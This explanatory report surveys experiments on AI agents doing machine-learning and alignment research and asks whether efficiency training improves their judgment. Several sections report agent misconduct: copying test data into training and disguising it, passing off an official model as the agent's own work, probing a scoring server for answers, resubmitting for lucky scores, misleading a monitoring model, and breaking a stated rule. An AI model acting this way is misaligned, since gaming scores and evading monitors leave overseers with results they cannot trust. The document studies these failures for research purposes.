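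The persona agent had planned to spend about two days exploring and to compare three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. It then trained models towards five hand-picked traits, such as formality and cheerfulness. It measured each trait mainly by how many of a model's words appeared on a word list for that trait.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure potentially circular. Training a model on formal text makes it use more formal words, so the score rises even if nothing else about the model changes. The lie-detecting probe had the same weakness, and faster code would not have fixed it in either case.

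The agent working on tables made a different mistake. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no signal from inside these models could give a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a kind of proof by example, since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen found that it closely matched existing methods.

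Small experiments made both agents too quick to give up on ideas. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working. A small test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea works is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.42$$

so the agent has learned very little. If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same negative result would reduce the chance to about 10%. Weaker models made a similar mistake on the speedrun when they dropped ideas after a single seed. Practice on noisy speed tasks could plausibly correct this habit, because an agent that discards good ideas will earn less reward. It is less likely to correct the choice of a circular measure, because speed tasks come with the measure already chosen.

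The agents had access to much of this criticism before they finished. AI reviewers working from the drafts raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. One reviewer pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish that no advantage existed. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

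Kirgis and colleagues think this gap between criticizing research and producing it could be useful for training. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, their verdicts could serve as a reward. But both papers deserved rejection, so the trial didn't test whether the reviewers would accept a good one.

### A second model and other explanations

To check whether the failures were specific to one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset whose contents had shifted, instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes. Otherwise it had many of the same problems, including experiments that were too small and the lack of an original contribution. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Much of that went to trying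 out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

The trial covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. A blind reviewer would not have had that comparison in mind. However, the main criticisms, such as the circular measure and the leap from six failures to a general claim, don't depend on preferring the reviewers' own approach.

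The set-up may have held the agents back in other ways. They had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative result. The software bug also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the public version's abilities in advanced AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

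Other projects have reported more success. One of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Another system, Zochi, working with some human help, had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

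Outsiders often can't check claims about agents' research ability. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking that their results were new. Success on speed tasks is much easier to verify, so it is harder to compare agents' research ability with their engineering ability.

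### Research tasks that come with a score

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial had to choose both a method and a way to judge it. Two other tests specify how results are scored but let agents choose the method, so they can show whether a clear goal is enough.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built tasks from five leading conference papers of 2025. They kept each paper's data, existing methods and scoring code but removed the new method it proposed. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the existing ones, usually within a day on a single GPU and with a model budget of $10 to $20.

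An agent using GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5%. On average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the smaller tasks within each project. Its weaknesses included impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas, and Kirgis and colleagues later saw similar weaknesses in stronger models. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

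In one run, though, the GPT-5 agent did better than the original paper's solution. The task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction, which is close to interpretability work. A safety team could use an agent that succeeds this rarely if the scoring code reliably identifies the good run. The results suggest that a clear score helps people find good research but isn't enough for an agent to produce it consistently.

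*PostTrainBench* tests a more familiar kind of engineering. Rank and colleagues gave agents a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and asked them to improve its score on one benchmark. Each agent had ten hours and one GPU, and could choose its own data and training method. The study used four small models and seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and medical questions.

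The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the official assistant versions of the same models scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. But the base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, and measured from that score, the agent closed only about 15% of the gap. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

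The agents did beat the official models on a few narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent trained the model only for this one. In other runs on this benchmark, the same agent trained on the test data because the dataset's files labelled it as training data. An AI judge looked for such runs and gave them the base model's score, but it could miss some.

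Other exploits were harder to excuse as mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. In one, it put test questions into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted an official model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade generating training data with OpenAI's models. Several hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway, perhaps because the rule was no longer in its working context.

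Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their own trial, where the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The two studies used different models, but Hacker-Opus showed a similar contrast, behaving well when there was no clear grader.

These scores also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on *PostTrainBench*, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later. Kirgis and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to turn a smaller model into a finished product, saving researchers several weeks. They add that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

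### What the comparison reveals about training

The table sets the recent tests beside each other, in order of how much the agent had to decide.

| Test | Agent | What the agent had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | Claude Mythos Preview | How to rewrite the code | 52 times faster; a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to make it 4 times faster |
| *PostTrainBench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Training data and method | 23.2%, against 51.1% for official models |
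| *ResearchGym* | GPT-5 | A new method | Beat existing methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | A new method and what would count as evidence | Original authors rejected both papers |

The agents did worse, relative to people, on tasks that left more of these decisions to them. This is reasonable evidence that recent agents are worse at judgment than at optimization. The tests also differ in budget, length and model, which makes the comparison less certain, but model age doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.

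It is much harder to work out what efficiency training contributed. Newer models tend to be better at most things because developers have used more computing power, better data and many kinds of training at once. Suppose a model's speed score $S$ and research score $R$ both depend on its general capability $g$:

$$S=g+u,\qquad R=g+v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are unrelated influences that each affect only one score, and $u$ includes all the effects of practice on speed tasks. If $g$ has variance 1 across models and $u$ and $v$ each have variance 0.25, the correlation between the two scores is $1/1.25$, or 0.8. The models that write the fastest code would usually be the best researchers too, even though efficiency training had not improved their research.

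Anthropic's models improved at both the training-code test and the test of next steps, but so much else changed from one model to the next that the improvement could have many causes. Almost any two skills that improve with each new generation of models will appear to be related.

The gap between the two skills is just as hard to interpret, because the same gap could appear whether the training helped with research, harmed it or had no effect. Suppose an efficiency-trained model scores 90 on speed and 20 on research. Without the training, it might have scored 15 on research, which would mean the training had helped a little. It might also have scored 20, which would mean no effect, or 25 if the training had narrowed the range of strategies it considers.

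The units make it even harder to compare rates of progress. A speed-up has no fixed upper limit, while reviewers either accept a paper or reject it. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent gets ten independent decisions right. If it gets each one right 80% of the time, about 11% of its projects will succeed. At 90%, about 35% will. A trial with two papers could therefore miss a considerable improvement in the agent's judgment.

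Comparing two copies of one model would keep general capability the same, but open-ended tests make this expensive. Testing both copies on 20 questions would produce 40 papers and, at $3,000 a run, could cost up to $120,000 in model usage alone. Experts who had worked on each question would also have to review everything. *ResearchGym* would cost at most $20 a run in model usage, or $800 for 40 runs. It could show whether efficiency training makes an agent better at inventing methods, but not whether the agent can choose a sound measure, because every task already includes one.

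## What happens when agents optimize alignment scores

In 2026 Anthropic published two trials in which agents did alignment research with the goal of raising a numerical score. People decided in advance what would count as evidence, a decision the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial had to make themselves. The agents in Anthropic's trials chose methods, wrote code and ran experiments. They scored very well, so the dispute is about how much of alignment research such scores can measure.

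### Learning from a weaker teacher

Companies train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. Once a model is better than people at a task, some of those judgments will be wrong, and the model may learn the mistakes. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the people. They train a stronger model on the weak model's judgments and check whether it ends up better than the weak model.

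*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published in April 2026, describes what agents made of this problem. The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to say which of two chat replies is better. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

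Here $a$ is accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 65% has a PGR of (65 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.25.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

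Some of the methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller updates. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction that seemed to track the right answer and gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with that direction.

The comparison with people favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, together they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods on the test data, so their score of 0.97 is probably too high.

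### Attempts to game the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics dataset, one agent found that the most common answer to each question was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a programming dataset, where the student had to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code against tests to get the answer. Agents also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next one.

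In another trick, agents extracted answers from the scoring server, which returned only a PGR. An agent changed only one test answer and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the team detected and disqualified these entries. Preventing them was harder, because limiting submissions worked only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours, and when the team closed one loophole, the agents found others. Some shortcuts also worked on the separate test questions that were meant to differ from the training data, so a good result there didn't prove that a method was sound.

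### Other datasets and a production model

Because the mathematics and programming data were easy to exploit, Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat replies and used the other two datasets to test finished methods. For these tests, they allowed changes to a method's settings but not its design. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

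The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of obtaining the model's preferences was too simple, and a single trial can't rule that out. Even so, the failure fits a pattern, because the agents had found something that worked for one pair of models and one dataset, much as Chanin's agent had found an autoencoder design that excelled on artificial data.

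The study also offers some evidence about the agents' judgment. During development, the agents did worse when the team made them follow a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to full experiment. With more freedom, they first ran small tests of the assumption behind an idea and ran full training only if the assumption held. They also did much worse with a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. These observations are preliminary, but they suggest that the agents could choose the next experiment sensibly when they had a score for the last one.

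### A research loop for ten alignment failures

The second trial, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. For each kind, the agents tried to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to misbehave less.

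Four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, picks a method, and writes a short paper describing it before getting any results. Monitoring models compare the paper with the code and block any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a more capable model. If the method passes, the agent has about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU to train the target model. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result and the code for the others to build on. It then begins a new session with notes on what it has already tried. The rounds continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

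The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method has closed, and then takes the geometric mean:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad \text{total}=(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on one benchmark has closed half the distance to a perfect score. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 of the distance on three benchmarks, its total score is the geometric mean, 0.22, although the ordinary average is 0.35. If it leaves any one benchmark unimproved, its total is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

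The agents proposed 1,601 methods. According to Anthropic, the best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result.

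Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early Opus model is a much more realistic target than a small open model, but the agent was optimizing the same score used for the comparison, and the audit covered only ten failures.

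### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The team implemented the ideas and trained each with three random seeds. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150.

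When an idea failed, an agent could adjust it and resubmit it after half an hour of training, but the researchers never saw a result. This matters a lot under a geometric mean, because one benchmark that fails to improve reduces the score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals closed 20%. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

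The two sides' best ideas on deception were much alike. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question, and both used the model's own answers as training data. The agents also added a refinement to stop the model from contradicting everything it was told. Much of the agents' lead may therefore have come from being able to test and revise. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

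### Research directions, variety and cheating

If the agents lacked research judgment, better starting ideas should have helped them. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, the team also compared agents that started from no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven runs of each kind. The differences were too small to separate from chance, and the agents with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

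This shows that the agents didn't need a person to choose among known approaches for them. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a survey of papers people had written. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on a single published technique.

The April study found the opposite about starting directions. Agents with different starting directions did much better than agents without them. Those without them soon converged on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human PGR. But Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, on a different problem and with an older model. In the jailbreak experiment, the five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

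Variety didn't track success in the August study either. Across the ten failures, it stayed level or fell slightly while the best score rose. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best score so far can never fall, whatever happens to variety. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as surprising. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

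Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may compensate for a lack of research taste. Both trials support this for problems with a score, where a quick test can pick out the best of 150 ideas, as it can for kernels. But running many experiments is a poor substitute for taste when each idea takes a month to test.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in 8 they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. The NanoGPT speedrun discourages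 this kind of resubmission by requiring enough runs to rule out luck.

The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they mostly stated what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that a model optimizing harder for a high score might hide what it was doing. This is a particular risk with agents that have learned to hack their rewards, as Hacker-Opus had.

### What more attempts would buy

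The work in these trials closely resembles a training speedrun. The agent starts with a working program and a fixed budget, changes the training method, receives a score and copies whatever helped other contestants. Most progress in both settings came from adapting published techniques. If practice on speedruns teaches an agent to adapt techniques well and to distrust lucky results, those skills should be useful for fixing any alignment failure that has a trusted score.

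Faster code should help too, because it allows more attempts. In the improvement curves, averaged over the ten failures, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Making four times as many attempts therefore raised the score by roughly a quarter, or about 12% per doubling if the gain is spread evenly.

Two longer runs, in which 12 agents worked for a week on ten failures at once, varied much more. The table shows the best score so far for each target model. A score of 20 can mean that all ten failures improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

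| Target model | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

For the smaller model, searching seven times as long raised the score 26% above its first-day level, or about 9% per doubling. For the larger model, the score nearly doubled between the first day and the third, but the next 112 submissions, about as many as the agents had already made, brought no improvement. Doubling the number of attempts can therefore improve the score a lot early in a search and not at all later.

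A higher score also doesn't guarantee a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked all methods with a positive score and audited four from different points in the ranking. The table gives the audited methods' Petri ratings, where 10 is the worst.

| Failure | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Middle | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
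| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The top method for deception was no better in the audit than the middle one. With only four methods for each of two failures, this could be a coincidence, and Chen and colleagues present it as an open question. If the pattern is general, a team would gain little safety from the last few points of the score, even if those points were easy to get.

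Faster training code would also speed up only part of the loop. Five agents working for 48 hours have 240 agent-hours, or about 1.6 hours for each of 150 methods, and training takes half an hour of that. By Amdahl's law, doubling the training speed would allow about 1.2 times as many attempts. If each doubling of attempts raises the final score by 12%, this would raise it by only about 3%. The gain would be larger if a run ended early, since training would then take a larger share of the time, or if the agents also sped up the scoring, which uses GPUs too.

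A team might do better to keep the number of attempts the same and use the extra speed to improve each one. The agents rarely used reinforcement learning because it didn't fit into 30 minutes on one GPU. Code that ran three times as fast would let them use some reinforcement learning methods within that limit. The training method mattered in one experiment on sycophancy, where agents that could use only ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap, while agents that could use any method closed 26%.

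Neither trial shows that the agents' skill came from efficiency rewards, because neither included a copy of the model with less practice on speed tasks. But Chen and colleagues have released their software, so other researchers could use it to run the two-copy test. At $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, so testing both copies on all ten failures would cost about $19,200, excluding GPUs. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so a convincing test would cost several times that amount. Like *ResearchGym*, the two-copy test would not test the choice of measure.

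### Decisions that people made in advance

People's choices did much to make the agents' gains meaningful. The researchers chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They also required agents to improve several benchmarks together. When they let a team of agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The agents were just as good at raising the score they were given, but that score was no longer a good guide to whether they had reduced the problem.

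Another example comes from the week-long runs. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests. For GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The team wrote this rule before the run. Without it, the agents would have finished with a much higher score and a less helpful model.

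The researchers' check on general ability was less effective. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals for the trained and untrained models didn't overlap. On a test with 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends roughly 6 points either way, so a model could lose about 12 points and still pass. For all ten failures, the best method made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and for five the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. The best method against reward hacking also lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 10 points. With four times as many questions, the check would catch losses of about 6 points, which is one way cheaper computation would directly improve the research.

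Agents can also help build the tests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, guesses what triggers it, writes harmful and harmless requests to test each guess, and trains the model on a mixture of them. Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate for sycophancy fell to about 5% on the agent's own test questions, but only from 68% to 42% on an established benchmark. The two tests measure different things, but a developer who saw only the agent's test results might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

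Some failures may have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for several days. If a failure occurs in 1% of five-day tasks, a team would need to run about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is 1,500 days of agent time to test a single method. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures, since their agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each took half an hour to train. The title of another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

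### Work that people can't reliably check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that some of the most important alignment problems will be hard to turn into scores. They distinguish crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because people will approve bad work and train agents to produce more of it.

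Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. A company can measure how well a model programs, but it can't safely test whether a powerful model will betray it by giving the model the chance. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful model.

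It must also combine the evidence. Suppose a developer starts out thinking it equally likely that a new model is safe or secretly working against it. Agents then write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of danger fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But perhaps all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing, the probability of danger is

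$$0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.001\approx 0.05$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times higher. Every paper could be correct given its assumptions and the conclusion would still be badly overconfident. No benchmark gives an agent the right answer here. The ten-failures study has a small version of this problem, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both conducted and graded the Petri audits in the main experiments.

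People make such mistakes too, and in most sciences later experiments correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be the deployment of a dangerous model. They also expect errors in agents' work to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

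Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about future systems, and they offer no experiment showing how common undetected errors will be. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial easily found the circular measure and the unsupported general claim. The argument also gives no reason to avoid automating the work that scores do capture. Chen and colleagues chose to study measurable failures partly because of this argument, since people's judgment of each result matters less when a method's success is measured by a benchmark fixed in advance.

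It does give a reason to doubt that agents will learn judgment by practicing efficiency tasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the suggestion that training agents on more and more checkable tasks will eventually make them good at tasks that can't be checked. Supporters can point out that models already write well, even though good writing has no formula. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, so developers could train for it directly. They think the same approach is unlikely to work where human feedback is unreliable.

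They see more promise in practicing on tasks that closely resemble the real one. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design better ones. Even this might fail if the existing tests don't measure honesty well. Speeding up a kernel has much less in common with designing an honesty test than predicting test results does. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could instead let agents learn to judge fuzzy work from imperfect human feedback. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, and fuzzy tasks don't have them.

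Researchers could still test particular kinds of practice using questions whose answers experts know but the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends, much as Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers. Researchers could compare how agents with and without efficiency training perform on these projects. This would provide evidence about whether judgment carries over, at least for questions that experts have answered.

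## Whether the speed-up favours safety or capabilities

An AI company can use the same agents to repair alignment failures and to build more capable models. If better engineering speeds up both, a safety team may do more research each month but less in total before a dangerous system arrives, because the system would arrive sooner. The effect on safety therefore depends on how much a change speeds up safety work compared with capabilities work, which is called its differential effect.

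### Safety work done before a given capability level

Suppose AI would reach some worrying level of capability in 39 months at the present pace, and that efficiency training makes capabilities work 1.3 times as fast, so AI reaches that level in 30 months instead. If the training also makes safety work 1.5 times as fast, safety researchers do 45 months' worth of work in that time, more than the 39 they would otherwise have done, and are better prepared. If it makes safety work only 1.2 times as fast, they do 36 months' worth and are worse prepared.

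Some preparation is limited by calendar time. Legislatures take time to pass laws, governments take time to negotiate, and a new inspectorate has to hire and train staff. People doing this work lose 9 of their 39 months however fast the research goes.

If capabilities work goes $a$ times as fast and safety work goes $b$ times as fast, the amount of safety research done before AI reaches a given capability level is multiplied by $b/a$. For safety work that can't be sped up because it depends on calendar time, the factor is $1/a$.

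| $a$ | $b$ | Safety research ($b/a$) | Calendar-bound work ($1/a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Even in the better case, there is 15% more research but 23% less time for law and diplomacy. If overall preparation were the geometric mean of research and that time, $b$ would have to exceed $a^2$, or 1.69 here, for the speed-up to improve it.

The boundary between safety and capabilities work is blurry. A researcher may need years to understand a hard problem, and extra assistants may not shorten that by much. But AI might help institutions work faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that institutions may not speed up along with AI, but allows that rapid progress could also push policymakers to act.

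Both factors measure only the difference the training makes. If AI companies would have found the same savings a month later anyway, $a$ is barely above 1, however good the kernels are.

### Cheaper computing and cheaper labour

Whether $b$ is larger than $a$ depends on what each field is short of. A faster kernel makes computing cheaper, while an agent that takes over debugging makes labour cheaper. Economists often combine two such inputs in a formula like

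$$\text{output}=C^{\beta}L^{1-\beta}$$

where $C$ is computing power, $L$ is labour and $\beta$ measures how much output depends on computing. If code runs twice as fast, the same machines do twice the work, and output rises by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. That is 1.52 when $\beta$ is 0.6 and 1.23 when it is 0.3. Cheaper computing therefore favours whichever field depends on it more. If capabilities research had the higher exponent and safety research the lower, doubling the speed of everyone's code would give a $b/a$ of 0.81.

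Labour includes both engineering and judgment, and efficiency training may affect them very differently. The next table gives each a separate exponent, using invented values. Capabilities research has exponents of 0.6 for computing, 0.3 for engineering and 0.1 for judgment. Safety research has 0.3 for computing, 0.3 for engineering and 0.4 for judgment.

| What doubles | Capabilities ($a$) | Safety ($b$) | $b/a$ |
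|---|---|---|---|
| Computing efficiency (product transfer) | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Engineering labour (skill transfer) | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Research judgment (judgment transfer) | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

If the real exponents are similar to these, the most certain effect of efficiency training is also the worst for the balance between safety and capabilities. Agents can clearly produce faster kernels, but there is very little evidence that practice on kernels improves their judgment.

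Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect extra labour to help safety more than capabilities. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what it would take to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. Greenblatt and Stastny think that making AI systems effective and well aligned at this work takes more thinking relative to computing power than capabilities work does. They therefore hope this part of safety will get easier as AI makes thinking more abundant.

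This is an expectation, and they give no measurement for it. It also concerns cognitive labour in general, including reasoning about questions with no clear answer. An agent that had learned only to write fast code would fill only the engineering part of the shortage.

Cheaper computing also makes AI labour cheaper, because agents run on GPUs. If faster code halves the cost of running an agent, a company can run twice as many for the same money. This matters more as agents do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

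More copies of an agent don't help with tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each unit of computing supplies more AI research labour, and fewer tasks still need a human. Efficiency gains mainly produce the first effect. Suppose only people can do 20% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research. By Amdahl's law, unlimited copies of today's agents could then make capabilities research up to 5 times faster and safety research up to 2 times faster.

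### What researchers have measured

Real values for the exponents are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues explain that spending shares can be used instead, because a company that spends its budget well will divide it in proportion to the exponents. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it should spend 60% on computing, since at that point an extra dollar buys as much progress when spent on computing as when spent on staff. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would leave at most two thirds for computing, which is consistent with the 0.6 used above.

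There seems to be no matching figure for safety research. Spending would also be a poor guide to the exponent for a safety team whose company rations GPUs. If the team asks for 1,000 GPUs and gets 100, its spending on computing is low because of the rationing, and its true exponent could be much higher.

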